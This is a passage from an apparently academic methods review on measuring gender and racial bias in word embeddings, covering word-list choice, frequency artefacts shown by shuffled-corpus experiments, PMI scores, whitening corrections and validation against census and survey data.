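Averaging over many words replaces the problem of choosing a word with that of choosing a list. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and tried to establish where each came from. They call the words on such lists "seeds"; sociologists often call them anchors. Some papers combined several sources. Seven extracted words from a corpus, seven reused lists from earlier bias research, six borrowed from the social sciences and five chose words by hand. Others used dictionaries, paid online workers or government statistics.

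Some of the lists contain the bias they are meant to detect. A list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", which guarantees an association between women and domestic work. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled". A list of unpleasant words that researchers have used to compare ethnic groups includes "jail" and "poverty", so a text that only reports that one group is poorer will appear to express dislike of that group.

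Lists for the same group can be very different. Antoniak and Mimno considered a hypothetical study of whether reviews of romances or reviews of history and biography portray women more negatively. They trained skip-gram vectors on each set of Goodreads reviews and measured the similarity between unpleasant words and six published "female" lists. The six lists gave consistent results in the romance reviews but varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so some lists showed a clear difference between the genres and others showed none. One list consisted of words such as "baker", "counselor", "nanny" and "socialite", which reflect stereotypes about women rather than refer specifically to women. Using it to study the gender of occupations would be circular, because the list already assumes that certain occupations are female.

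Antoniak and Mimno measured how well two word lists separate by ranking the whole vocabulary along the line between them and taking the difference between the lists' average ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. On Wikipedia text, a published pair of lists labelled "female" and "male", with the female list beginning "sister", "mother", "aunt", scored 0.91. Another published pair with the same labels, which has "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" in one list and "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards" in the other, scored 0.38.

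Antoniak and Mimno found that pairing can matter a great deal, though only for some measures. In vectors trained on *New York Times* articles, the difference vectors of correctly matched gender pairs had one dominant principal component, which disappeared when the pairs were shuffled. But for words about social class, shuffled pairs produced a component that explained more of the variance than the one from obvious pairs such as "richest" and "poorest". A measure built on principal components, such as Direct Bias, therefore depends on how the words are paired, while the mean-cosine difference does not.

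The lists were hard to obtain. Some existed only in program code, different sources for the same project conflicted, and Antoniak and Mimno never found the full list for one paper.

### The spread behind an average

An average also hides how much a target's cosines with the words in a group vary. A target with cosines of 0.2 to all four words in a group has the same average as one with cosines of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. In the second case, the result depends heavily on which words the researcher picked.

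The main criticism of WEAT and mean average cosine in Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, is that both measures average the cosines for each word and then run a significance test on the averages as if they were the raw data. The test does not account for how many cosines went into each average or how much they varied. In vectors trained on Reddit posts, stereotypes about Muslims were generally the attributes nearest to "muslim", as one would expect. For "priest", the nearest attributes were ordinary words about people, and the stereotypes followed no clear pattern. A single score for religious bias combines the results for both words.

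The size of the problem is easy to estimate for the mean-cosine difference. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak give 0.08 as the typical standard deviation of cosine distances for neutral words. With eight unmatched words per group, the standard error of the score is then

√(0.08²/8 + 0.08²/8) = 0.04,

which is larger than the standard deviation of 0.03 that Lewis and Lupyan found among the scores of thousands of English words. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 128 words per group. Matching the words in pairs helps, since the relevant spread is then that of the scores from the separate pairs. Context words are not a random sample from anything, so these standard errors are only a guide. They do suggest that a score of 0.05 from eight unmatched words could easily have come out near zero with eight others.

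Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also tried to show that WEAT finds bias where none exists, but their evidence for this is weaker. They drew all the cosine distances for two sets of eight words from the same normal distribution, so there was no real difference to find, and picked out an unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27. They report that about 38 per cent of such samples have an effect size at least as extreme. Under Caliskan and colleagues' definition of effect size, the share should be below 1 per cent. An ordinary t-test confirms this, and it fits the *p*-value of 0.0086 that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak obtained by regrouping the words in their example. The axis of their plot of simulated effect sizes also runs to 5, although the effect size cannot exceed 2, so they probably calculated something else in that simulation.

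Their point about spread does not depend on the simulation. Regrouping the target words tests whether these targets differ when measured against these context words, and it cannot tell anyone what would have happened with a different list. (It has further weaknesses when the lists are short.)

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead propose a hierarchical model of the individual distances. For each word that names a social group, it estimates the average distance to stereotypes about that group, stereotypes about other groups, neutral words, and ordinary words about people. It assumes that the averages for different words come from a common distribution, which pulls extreme estimates based on little data towards the rest. Each estimate has an interval, and for the published lists on religion, gender and race, these intervals were fairly wide and the average differences between the four kinds of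 attribute were not very large. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend using control words and longer lists than the 5 to 50 words common in the literature. Ordinary words about people are especially useful as controls, because any word for a person may lie closer to "priest" than "table" does, even without a stereotype.

### Groups without natural pairs

English marks gender in pronouns, kinship terms and many nouns, which makes word pairs easy to find, but it has no similar marking for race. Valentini and colleagues avoided "black" and "white" because they are ambiguous, but "african" and "european" also refer to continents, so a score based on them may reflect geography or wildlife as well as people. Joseph and Morgan found that embeddings reflect people's survey answers much better for gender than for race, and poor context words could be one reason.

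Many researchers use personal names instead. Surnames work badly when two groups share them, which is why Garg and colleagues left out Black Americans. In Antoniak and Mimno's collection, a list of Black surnames and a list of White surnames both include "Harris" and "Robinson", and the two lists have a separation of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A name in both groups adds the same cosine to both averages, so it cancels if the groups are the same size. If each list has 20 names and 15 are on both, the score is one quarter of what the five remaining names on each side would give by themselves. This smaller score can suggest little bias, but it depends on only ten names instead of forty.

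First names overlap less but carry other information. One published list for African Americans includes "Tanisha", "Tia", "Lakisha" and "Latoya", all women's names. If the list for the other group has a different mix of men and women, the score will also reflect gender. It can reflect age in the same way, because names go in and out of fashion. Rare names may be missing from a small corpus. Researchers usually drop missing words, so a comparison of two newspapers may use a shorter list for one than for the other.

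*Anchoring race* (2026) compared several ways of choosing words for race in three sets of vectors, trained on Google News, South African news and Wikipedia. Names generally worked well. Lists of sub-Saharan African and European names gave more stable results than the other categories, carried over better from one set of vectors to another, and correlated most strongly with human ratings. American names carried over less well, which is a problem because much of the research on race in embeddings has used them. This suggests that a list that is adequate for text from one country can be poor for text from another.

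Even when the names for both groups are well chosen, the groups may not be equivalent. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), published in *Social Science Computer Review*, disputes the assumption that the two poles of a race dimension are symmetrical and equally informative. It draws on research on normativity, the treatment of one group as the unmarked default. For instance, a newspaper is more likely to write "a black lawyer" than "a white lawyer", much as writers specify "male nurse".

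The subtraction can hide such an imbalance. Suppose that occupations' average cosines with Black names range from 0 to 0.2, while those with White names are all close to 0.15. Nearly all the variation in the scores then comes from the Black names. A researcher who ranks the occupations from "most Black" to "most White" is mostly ranking them by closeness to Black names, and the ranking doesn't show which occupations writers associate with White people.

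### Testing a list before using it

One simple way to check a word list before scoring with it is to measure how parallel the difference vectors of its base pairs are, much as Zhang and colleagues did when they found an average cosine of 0.5. The function *test_anchors*, in a free package for the statistical language R, offers such a measure, called PairDir. Its documentation quotes a 2023 paper by Boutyline and Johnston, who found that PairDir explained the accuracy of an axis better than other reliability measures did. PairDir is designed for matched pairs, but the function can also compare every word in one list with every word in the other, so it can handle surnames, though much more slowly.

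Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025; published in *Sociological Methodology*, August 2026), in *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, proposed a check for a list of anchor words that does not require pairs. A program creates a series of artificial documents. The first consist largely of words from the list, and later ones contain more and more words from outside it. The program measures each document's similarity to the direction that the list defines, then fits a line relating this similarity to the amount of list vocabulary in the document. The slope of the line is the anchor reliability coefficient. If the listed words represent the direction well, similarity should fall quickly as other words replace them. Taylor and colleagues validated the coefficient against dictionaries compiled by experts and by the public, and against social media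 posts labelled by experts.

This is somewhat circular because the same words define the direction and fill the documents. Eight vectors at right angles to one another each have a cosine of 1/√8, or 0.35, with their average, so even a meaningless list should produce a positive slope. The R function tests against a slope of zero by default, which is an easy test to pass. Users would do better to compare their slope with the published paper's baselines or with the slopes of random lists of the same length.

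Both checks measure whether the words on a list belong together, not whether they represent the intended concept. A list of women's names from the 1920s and men's names from the 1990s might pass either check and still measure age as much as gender. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Bias Silhouette Analysis*, test measures and word lists on one model known to be biased and another known to be unbiased. According to Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, none of the measures examined, including WEAT, could reliably distinguish the two models in every case.

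Human judgements can supplement a weak word list. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, combined directions built from word lists with people's ratings of where certain words belong. The combination predicted ratings of size, danger, formality and complexity markedly better than the word lists alone, especially where the lists had done badly. They did not test social groups. A study of bias would need to use the method with care, since raters' own stereotypes could enter a measure meant to detect stereotypes in the text.

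### What a careful user should report

Antoniak and Mimno ask researchers to report the complete word lists, where they came from and why they were chosen, either in the paper or somewhere equally easy to find. Users of the mean-cosine difference should also report which words were missing from the vocabulary, since the list actually used may be shorter than the one printed.

The score of an important target word should come with its two group averages and the score from each pair. In the worked example, "nurse" scored 0.088, the average of 0.336 for one pair and −0.160 for the other. A reader can calculate a standard error of 0.248 from the two pair scores, almost three times the score for "nurse". Where words have no partners, a reader can calculate the standard error from the spread of the cosines within each group.

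With longer lists, it is worth recomputing the score with each pair left out in turn. Removing a pair from a list of *k* changes the score by the average minus that pair's own score, divided by *k* − 1. If ten pairs average 0.05 and one of them scores 0.32, the other nine average only 0.02, so the finding largely reflects one pair of words.

A second word list for the same groups, preferably compiled by someone else, gives a better test than any calculation on the first. A user should also score some control words, including ordinary words for people, and report how many targets change sign between the lists. If the study concerns a corpus, the user should also average over several trained models, as Antoniak and Mimno recommend in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, and as Jurafsky and Martin also advise. A user who prefers "she" and "he" alone, in order to know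 exactly where a shift comes from, should describe the result as the association with those two pronouns, and add at least one other pair before calling it the word's gender association.

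## Experiments that change the text while keeping the associations fixed

Nobody knows the true strength of the link between "engineer" and men in Wikipedia. Comparing two measures on existing vectors can therefore show that they agree, but not that either is right. Experimenters can avoid this problem by altering the text so that they know the correct result in advance. Valentini and colleagues did this in two studies. In the first, they destroyed every association in Wikipedia while keeping the word counts, and in the second, they changed the count of a single context word. The mean-cosine difference gave wrong results in both studies.

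### Wikipedia in random order

The first study started from a relationship between word frequency and gender scores in pretrained vectors. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news text, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words tended to have male scores, and rarer words tended to have female ones. In the Google News vectors, the 100 most frequent words leaned clearly male. Valentini and colleagues found similar patterns in vectors they trained on the 2021 English Wikipedia. These patterns alone did not prove that the scores were flawed, because frequent words might actually appear in more male contexts.

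To find out, they put the corpus's 1.7 billion words in random order. Each word kept its count but got random neighbours, so "nurse" no longer had more in common with "she" than with "he". They made five shuffled copies, trained skip-gram and GloVe vectors on each, and averaged every word's five scores. The vocabulary contained 222,144 words, all with at least 100 occurrences. The context groups were the usual eight words each:

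| Female word | Occurrences | Male word | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 3,517,570 | he | 11,815,189 |
| her | 3,720,408 | him | 1,811,552 |
| hers | 5,706 | his | 9,603,118 |
| woman | 236,954 | man | 443,881 |
| girl | 141,616 | boy | 124,326 |
| sister | 179,511 | brother | 287,544 |
| daughter | 294,043 | son | 541,828 |
| female | 282,159 | male | 181,471 |

With both algorithms, the average score became more male as words became more frequent, whereas a sound measure would have produced scores scattered around zero at every frequency. The effect was large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. Rare words had female scores on average with GloVe and slightly male ones with skip-gram.

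The effect size described as "large" here is a frequency band's average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores in that band. This standard deviation is probably small, because shuffling removes the real differences between words and averaging five runs removes some of the noise. The effect size therefore indicates how consistent the error is, and it can be large even if each word's score changes only modestly.

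The choice of gender words may have contributed to the result. The male words occur three times as often as the female ones in total, although "boy" and "male" are rarer than their partners. The widest gap by far is between "his" and "hers", because "her" is the counterpart of both "him" and "his". "Hers" is also the only rare word of the sixteen. Since GloVe tends to give words of similar frequency similar vectors, "hers" could by itself make rare target words more similar to the female group. Valentini and colleagues did not rerun the test without "hers", but in their second study they found a strong frequency effect using only "she" and "he".

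### Removing "he" from Wikipedia

In the second study, Valentini and colleagues deleted randomly chosen sentences containing "he" until the word occurred about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. The count of "she" fell by less than a tenth. The remaining sentences with "he" are a random sample of the originals, so "he" keeps the same kinds of neighbours in the same proportions. They trained skip-gram, FastText and GloVe vectors on each version and rescored 4,384 words from the Glasgow Norms, a collection of about 5,500 English words that people rated for how feminine or masculine they seem.

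The scores moved as "he" became rarer, and the direction depended on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Frequent target words | Rarer target words |
|---|---|---|
| skip-gram | more female | little change |
| FastText | more female | more female |
| GloVe | more female | more male |

With FastText, the scores in every frequency band shifted in the same direction, and once "he" was rare enough, all the words had female scores. Someone who looked up only "beauty" in those vectors would find a female association and not know that "battle" had one too.

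The distortion was strongest in GloVe. Frequent target words moved towards whichever pronoun was more frequent, and rare target words towards whichever was rarer, so the ranking of the words changed as well as the signs of their scores. When "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle", "new" and "art" had higher female scores than "hostess", while "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler", "battle" or "war". Words that are gendered by definition, such as "daughter" and "grandpa", were no more resistant than stereotyped words. When Valentini and colleagues made "she" rarer instead of "he", GloVe and skip-gram showed the same dependence on frequency. FastText behaved differently, and they had no explanation.

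These reversals required extreme changes. In the version with 10,000 occurrences of "he", "she" is over 300 times as frequent, a gap that few historians will encounter in a corpus. The version with a million occurrences is closer to real conditions because it roughly inverts the original ratio of "he" to "she". Very wide frequency gaps are more likely between lists of names.

Deleting sentences changes the contexts of other words as well as the count of "he". Many of the deleted sentences that contained "war" must also have contained "his" or "him", so the remaining contexts of "war" may really be less male. This could explain part of the movement of frequent words towards "she", but not why GloVe moved rare words towards "he".

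The repeated experiments with other contrasts are less open to this objection. Valentini and colleagues used "african" against "european" to measure ethnic associations, and "rich" against "poor" to measure associations with wealth. They set the number of occurrences of "european" and "poor" in turn to a million, 100,000 and 10,000, duplicating sentences to reach the million. "European" originally occurs about 380,000 times and "poor" about 160,000 times in 78 million sentences, so these changes affected at most about one per cent of the corpus. The scores still shifted in much the same way as they had for gender.

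### How random text produces a pattern

To trace the cause, Valentini and colleagues drew 500 random pairs of words for every combination of frequency bands and averaged their cosines. In shuffled text, the average should be the same for every combination. But in all three algorithms, words that occurred more than about 10,000 times were much more similar to one another than other words were. Consistent with this, a principal component analysis showed that the two directions along which the skip-gram vectors varied most both followed word frequency, in ordinary Wikipedia and even more clearly in the shuffled copy.

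Valentini and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation based on the neighbouring words used to train skip-gram, which they support with similarities measured after each training pass but do not prove. In shuffled text, the neighbours of a very frequent word are a broad, almost perfectly average mixture of the vocabulary. Every other frequent word has nearly the same mixture, so training moves all their vectors in the same direction. A word with 100 occurrences has far fewer neighbours, and their mixture is uneven by chance, so the vectors of rare words scatter. During the first pass through the text, the vectors of rare words have probably moved little from their random starting positions. With each further pass, frequency accounts for more of the differences between vectors.

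Word frequency can affect the bias score because, with one word per group, the score depends on the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". If "he" lies further along the frequency direction than "she", that difference reflects frequency as well as gender, and frequent target words end up on the male side.

Valentini and colleagues trained embeddings on the shuffled corpus with 78 combinations of algorithm and settings, varying the window width, the number of noise words and whether to add each word's two vectors. Similarity depended on frequency in every combination, and no setting reliably weakened the dependence for cosines.

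### Two measures with the same error

Valentini and colleagues repeated the analysis with a similarity based on Euclidean (straight-line) distance and found the same kind of dependence on frequency, so cosine similarity is not the cause. Adding each word's two vectors together made no difference for cosines but strengthened the dependence for distances.

This weakens the evidence from agreement between measures. Suppose that real associations and a frequency error contribute equally to the variation in two scores, and that each score also has independent noise with a tenth of the variance of either contribution. The two scores then correlate at 0.95 with each other, but each correlates at only 0.69 with the real associations. Garg and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and above between distance and cosine, which one would expect whether or not frequency had distorted both. RIPA and the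 neighbourhood metric use the same vectors, so their agreement with the mean-cosine difference is open to the same doubt, although neither study put them through the shuffling test.

A more informative comparison is with a measure that does not use vectors at all.

### The PMI score

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For a target word *x* and a group of words A,

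PMI(x, A) = log [ P(x, A) / (P(x) P(A)) ],

where P(x, A) is the probability of finding *x* within a fixed window of any word in A. The bias score is the PMI with group A minus the PMI with group B. The two terms share the factor P(x), which cancels, and P(x, A) / P(A) is the probability of finding *x* near a group A word, written P(x | A). So

PMI(x, A) − PMI(x, B) = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ].

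In the 2014 English Wikipedia, "nurse" has a score of 1.316. Since e^1.316 is 3.73, "nurse" is 3.73 times as likely to occur near the female words as near the male words.

The frequency of the context words also cancels out of the score, at least on average. Suppose a word fills 400 of the 10 million positions near female words and 200 of the 20 million near male words. Its rates are 40 and 10 per million, so the ratio is 4 and the score is log 4, or 1.39. Randomly deleting nine tenths of the sentences with male words would leave the word in about 20 of 2 million positions near male words, so the score would stay about the same.

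The shuffling study supports this. Valentini and colleagues found no clear relation between PMI scores and word frequency in the shuffled copies. The scores skewed slightly male at all frequencies, so this measure is not perfectly neutral either. The scores of rare words also varied widely. The formula is undefined when a word never occurs near one of the groups, so they added 0.01 to avoid a count of zero. In their corpus, a word that occurs five times near male words and never near female ones would then score about −5, nearly four times as far from zero as "nurse", and most of that score would come from the arbitrary 0.01.

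PMI also pools the counts within each group instead of weighting the words equally. With these lists, "she" and "her" make up 86 per cent of the occurrences in the female group, and "he" and "his" make up the same share in the male group, so the PMI score is largely a comparison of these pronouns.

### A confidence interval from counts

Since the score is a ratio of probabilities, it has a standard confidence interval. Valentini and colleagues point out that a target word fills only a tiny share of the positions near any group. The ratio of probabilities is then almost equal to the odds ratio, the same ratio calculated with the positions that the word does not fill as the denominators. The standard error of the log odds ratio is approximately

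SE = √(1/n_A + 1/n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of times the target occurs near each group, and the 95 per cent interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

In the example with counts of 400 and 200, the standard error is 0.087, and the word is between 3.4 and 4.7 times as likely near the female words as near the male words. Deleting male sentences until the counts are 400 and 20 leaves the score unchanged but widens the interval to 2.6 to 6.3. With counts of 4 and 2 and the same ratio, the interval would run from 0.7 to 22, which includes 1, the ratio for no association.

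The formula treats co-occurrences as independent, but they come in clusters, since a single article about a nurse may contain "she" thirty times. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

The usual test for cosine scores is a permutation test on the context words. It pools the sixteen words, repeatedly splits them into two new groups of eight, and counts how often the resulting score is at least as far from zero as the original. For occupations scored with skip-gram vectors, only the two with the highest female scores were significant after correcting for testing many words at once. Most occupations were significant by the PMI test. Valentini and colleagues concluded that permutation tests lack power when lists are short.

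The two tests also check different things. The permutation test checks whether the target's cosines separate these female words from these male ones, given how much the cosines vary within each group. The PMI test holds the words fixed and checks whether their counts could be due to chance. In a corpus of more than a billion words, few counts are due to chance, so a significant PMI score may still be very small. With only "she" and "he", the permutation test cannot work because there are only two words to shuffle, but the PMI test still can.

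### Comparison with jobs, names and ratings

Valentini and colleagues compared the scores with two sets of American statistics that Caliskan and colleagues had used: the percentage of women in various occupations, and the percentage of women among people with various androgynous first names. The occupation percentages had a correlation of 0.69 with the PMI scores and 0.71 with both the skip-gram and GloVe scores. For names, the correlation was 0.78 with PMI and 0.75 with both embeddings.

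The paper's final version, by Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, added a corpus of film and television subtitles and the human ratings from the Glasgow Norms:

| Corpus and outside data | PMI | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, occupations | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia, first names | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
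| Wikipedia, human ratings | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| subtitles, occupations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| subtitles, first names | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| subtitles, human ratings | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

No method is best throughout. The only large difference is for occupations in the subtitles, where skip-gram did much better than the other two methods. The gap shrinks when noisy scores are given less weight, which raises the correlation to 0.81 for PMI and 0.89 for skip-gram.

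The scores can still disagree about particular words. If two measures have correlations of 0.69 and 0.71 with the same third quantity, their correlation with each other can be anything from about −0.02 to 1. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* reports, for instance, that "evil" in the subtitles leans male by PMI and female by an embedding score. The PMI score leans male because "evil" occurs at a higher rate near male words. The embedding score is harder to explain because it could come from any of the thousands of neighbours that "evil" shares with the female words.

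PMI's main weakness is sparse data. "Nurture" has a significant PMI score in Wikipedia, but its rarer synonym "nourish" does not. A researcher who chose "nourish" could not tell whether the word is neutral or the corpus is too small. An embedding gives synonyms similar vectors, but PMI users have to add a word's synonyms and other forms to the list themselves.

### First-order measures rebuilt from vectors

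Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) measured direct co-occurrence without relying on raw counts in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, an earlier title for the work on smoothed co-occurrence. They used the context vectors that skip-gram learns and most users discard. With these vectors, a trained model can estimate the probability that "nurse" and "she" are true neighbours. They divided this estimate by the square root of the product of two averages, one for each word, to correct for words that get high estimates with everything. They then averaged the results over the female words and subtracted the average over the male words. For GloVe, they used the dot product of the two vectors. Both versions smooth the counts, so they give an estimate even for words that never occur together.

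They argued that cosines include irrelevant contexts. To show this, they split each occupation's bias score into the contributions of individual context words. The largest female contributions for "nurse" came from "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina", and the largest male ones from "enlisted", "surgeon", "sergeant", "apprenticed" and "electrician". For "CEO", "billionaire" and "banker" were among the largest male contributions. Most of these words are not about gender as such. Whether that makes them irrelevant depends on the purpose, since someone studying stereotypes may want to know that "CEO" shares contexts about money and banking with words for men.

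Rekabsaz and colleagues then compared the scores with the share of women in 40 occupations from American labour statistics and 96 from the census. These are the Pearson correlations, with "PPMI" standing for a table of PMI values in which zeros replace the negative ones:

| Model | 40 occupations, cosine | 40 occupations, direct | 96 occupations, cosine | 96 occupations, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
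| PPMI | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| GloVe | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| skip-gram | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

They describe the direct measure as consistently better, which is true for skip-gram and the table of counts. With GloVe, however, the cosine did better on the 40 occupations, and the two measures did about equally well on the 96. For the embeddings, the direct measure's gains are no more than 0.05, which fits the small differences that Valentini and colleagues found.

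Rekabsaz and colleagues also added a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped, such as "she" for "he" and vice versa. The scores of all the occupations they examined moved towards zero on both measures, as they should. But the swap removes the frequency gap between "she" and "he" along with the gender associations, so the result cannot show which of the two produced the original scores. They also did not test whether the rebuilt measure keeps the frequency error of the vectors it is computed from.

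### Name frequency and racial attitudes

Frequency can also create a convincing but false result in ordinary text. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) used 1.12 billion American tweets from 214 metropolitan areas. The researchers trained a word2vec model on a sample from all the areas, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each one. They used each area's vectors to calculate a WEAT score, which measured how much closer White names were than Black names to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones.

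The scores had a correlation of 0.23 with the average result of residents who took the Implicit Association Test, and the same correlation with stated preference for White people. Both correlations remained after controlling for poverty, education, population and region. However, areas with higher anti-Black scores had less racial resentment in surveys, less opposition to affirmative action and less residential segregation, the opposite of what one would expect.

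After van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of Black names among all the names in an area's tweets, the two correlations of 0.23 fell to 0.06 and 0.10, and none of the five relationships was significant. Their explanation is that positive words are generally more frequent than negative ones, and embeddings place words of similar frequency together. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so the embeddings for those areas place them near negative words, whatever people write about them.

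They call all the correlations spurious, which is a slight overstatement because the coefficient for segregation was −0.12 both with the ordinary controls, where it was significant, and with the control for names, where it was not. The evidence that the correlations are spurious is strong for the two direct measures of prejudice. The study matters here because it concerns race and its frequency differences arose naturally.

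### Corrections for frequency

The simplest remedy is to balance the frequencies of the two groups of context words. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing words so that the groups have similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents at random before training until the averages are similar. Neither is easy with several words per group, because a document that contains "she" also contains other words from the lists. Van Loon and colleagues recommend measuring the frequency of the names and including it as a control. This works when comparing many corpora, but not for a single score.

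Another approach changes the vectors after training. Centring subtracts the average vector from every word's vector, and whitening then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. A little algebra shows what centring can do. If μ is the average vector, the projection of a centred word on the difference between two context words is

(x − μ) · (a − b) = x · (a − b) − μ · (a − b).

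The last term is the same for every target. Centring therefore removes a shift that affects all words equally, like the one in FastText that made every word score as female, but it cannot remove an effect that moves frequent and rare words in opposite directions, like the one in GloVe. This is only approximate for cosines, because centring also changes the vectors' lengths. Whitening is more likely to remove the frequency effect, because it shrinks the directions with the most variation, which are the ones that follow frequency. It would also shrink a direction of real social meaning if the words varied a great deal along it.

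An ordinary average of word vectors counts "the" and "scintillation" equally, although "the" makes up about 6 per cent of English text. In *Zipfian Whitening*, Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) weighted each word by its frequency when calculating the average and the variation. On a standard test of sentence similarity, scored out of 100, this raised GloVe's score from 46.2 to 66.9 and word2vec's from 57.0 to 66.5, while ordinary whitening gave 52.2 and 56.0. They tested how well the vectors capture the meaning of sentences, so it is unknown whether the method also corrects bias scores.

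Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, applied the unweighted version of whitening to bias scores. They were concerned with anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to crowd into a few directions, which makes unrelated words look similar. Whitening reduced the average cosine between random pairs from 0.19 to 0.04 in their GloVe vectors and from 0.06 to 0.01 in word2vec. Across ten standard WEAT comparisons, one GloVe result and three word2vec results gained or lost significance.

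Whitening affected the gender and race tests differently. For men's and women's names with words for career and family, the effect size fell only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec. In word2vec, however, mathematics and science were no longer significantly more male-associated than the arts. For the longest lists of European-American and African-American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, the GloVe effect size fell from 0.95 to 0.24, and the result was no longer significant in either static embedding. With the two shorter lists of names, the effects shrank but remained significant. The frequency explanation would predict a large fall for names, but Ono and colleagues did not test frequency separately, and the true size of the association is unknown. Their whitening improved GloVe's match with human judgements of word similarity on both word-level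 tests, but improved word2vec's match on one and worsened it on the other. They recommend reporting results with and without whitening side by side.

Another kind of correction adds an error margin for rare words. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) presents GloVe-V, a method that keeps the context vectors and adjustment terms of a finished GloVe model fixed. Each word's own vector is then the solution of a weighted regression on its co-occurrence counts, and the regression provides standard errors. These errors carry over to cosines and bias scores, and they grow as words become rarer. The method requires a word to have more distinct neighbours than the vector has entries. In a *New York Times* corpus, only 36 per cent of words met this condition with 300-dimensional vectors, compared with 96 per cent with 50-dimensional vectors.

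Vallebueno and colleagues measured how much closer Asian surnames were than White surnames to words such as "devious" and "bizarre" in American texts from 1900 to 1999. The score rose with the frequency of the Asian surnames, so the common practice of dropping rare names would have exaggerated it. They attribute this to famous people, since names like "Mao" dominate the most frequent surnames. The score showed no significant trend from decade to decade once error margins were included.

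GloVe-V does not replace balancing or whitening, because it widens the interval around a score but does not change the score itself. In shuffled text, a frequent word would probably get a narrow interval around the wrong value.

Researchers can also run the shuffling test on their own corpus. If "engineer" scores no further from zero in the real text than in several shuffled copies, its score is not evidence of an association. On a four-core desktop computer, skip-gram took about two hours for each pass through the shuffled Wikipedia, and most corpora in social research are far smaller.

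## Checks against censuses, human ratings and readers

Shuffling a corpus shows whether a bias score finds associations that do not exist. But checking whether scores from ordinary text mean what researchers take them to mean requires a comparison with something outside the vectors. Researchers have used census figures, surveys of stereotypes, psychological tests and the impressions of people who read samples of the text.

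The same score can agree with one of these checks and disagree with another. Most American librarians are women, but in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) found that people judged English Wikipedia passages about librarians to lean male. Bommasani and Liang think this is because Wikipedia mostly covers high-ranking posts, such as the Librarian of Congress, that men have usually held. A male score for "librarian" in vectors trained on Wikipedia would then accurately reflect the text but not the gender makeup of American librarians.

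The difference matters most to media researchers. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (2025) gives the example of researchers who use bias scores to argue that newspapers' portrayal of minorities has diverged from social facts. Agreement with social facts cannot validate a measure for that purpose, because the researchers expect the text and the facts to disagree. They need evidence that the score matches what the newspapers wrote or what readers took from it.

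### Occupations and the census

In the best-known check against social data, Garg and colleagues compared the scores of occupations in the Google News vectors with American job statistics for 2015. They used relative norm distance, which ranks words almost exactly as the mean-cosine difference does. The squared correlation, r², was 0.499, so the scores and women's share of the jobs shared about half their variance. The preprint, which used the logarithm of the proportion of women, gives 0.46. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2023), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, quote the result as a correlation of 0.50, but the correlation is the square root of r², or 0.71.

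Garg and colleagues made many such comparisons. The last column here is the square root of the r² they report:

| Outside data | r² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| women's share of occupations, 2015 | 0.499 | 0.71 |
| the same, professional occupations only | 0.595 | 0.77 |
| women's share of occupations, weakest decade from 1910 to 1990 | 0.123 | 0.35 |
| crowdsourced ratings of occupations as male or female | 0.655 | 0.81 |
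| ratings of adjectives from 1977 and 1990, weaker of the two | 0.095 | 0.31 |
| Hispanic share of occupations, 2010 | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Asian share of occupations, 2010 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| surveyed stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933 to 1969 | 0.146 | 0.38 |
| change in those stereotypes, 1933 to 1969 | 0.472 | 0.69 |

The historical results come from a separate set of vectors for each decade, trained on American books and other texts. Scores and job shares correlated significantly in every decade, though the weakest correlation was half as large as that in the Google News vectors.

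Occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored somewhat closer to the male words in every decade, rather than at zero. Even in the Google News vectors, the regression put them slightly on the male side, between −0.021 and −0.002. The preprint had described the lines for the separate decades as passing roughly through zero, so the published version is less favourable to the score here. A historian who takes every male score to mean that men outnumbered women will misjudge some occupations that had equal numbers of both.

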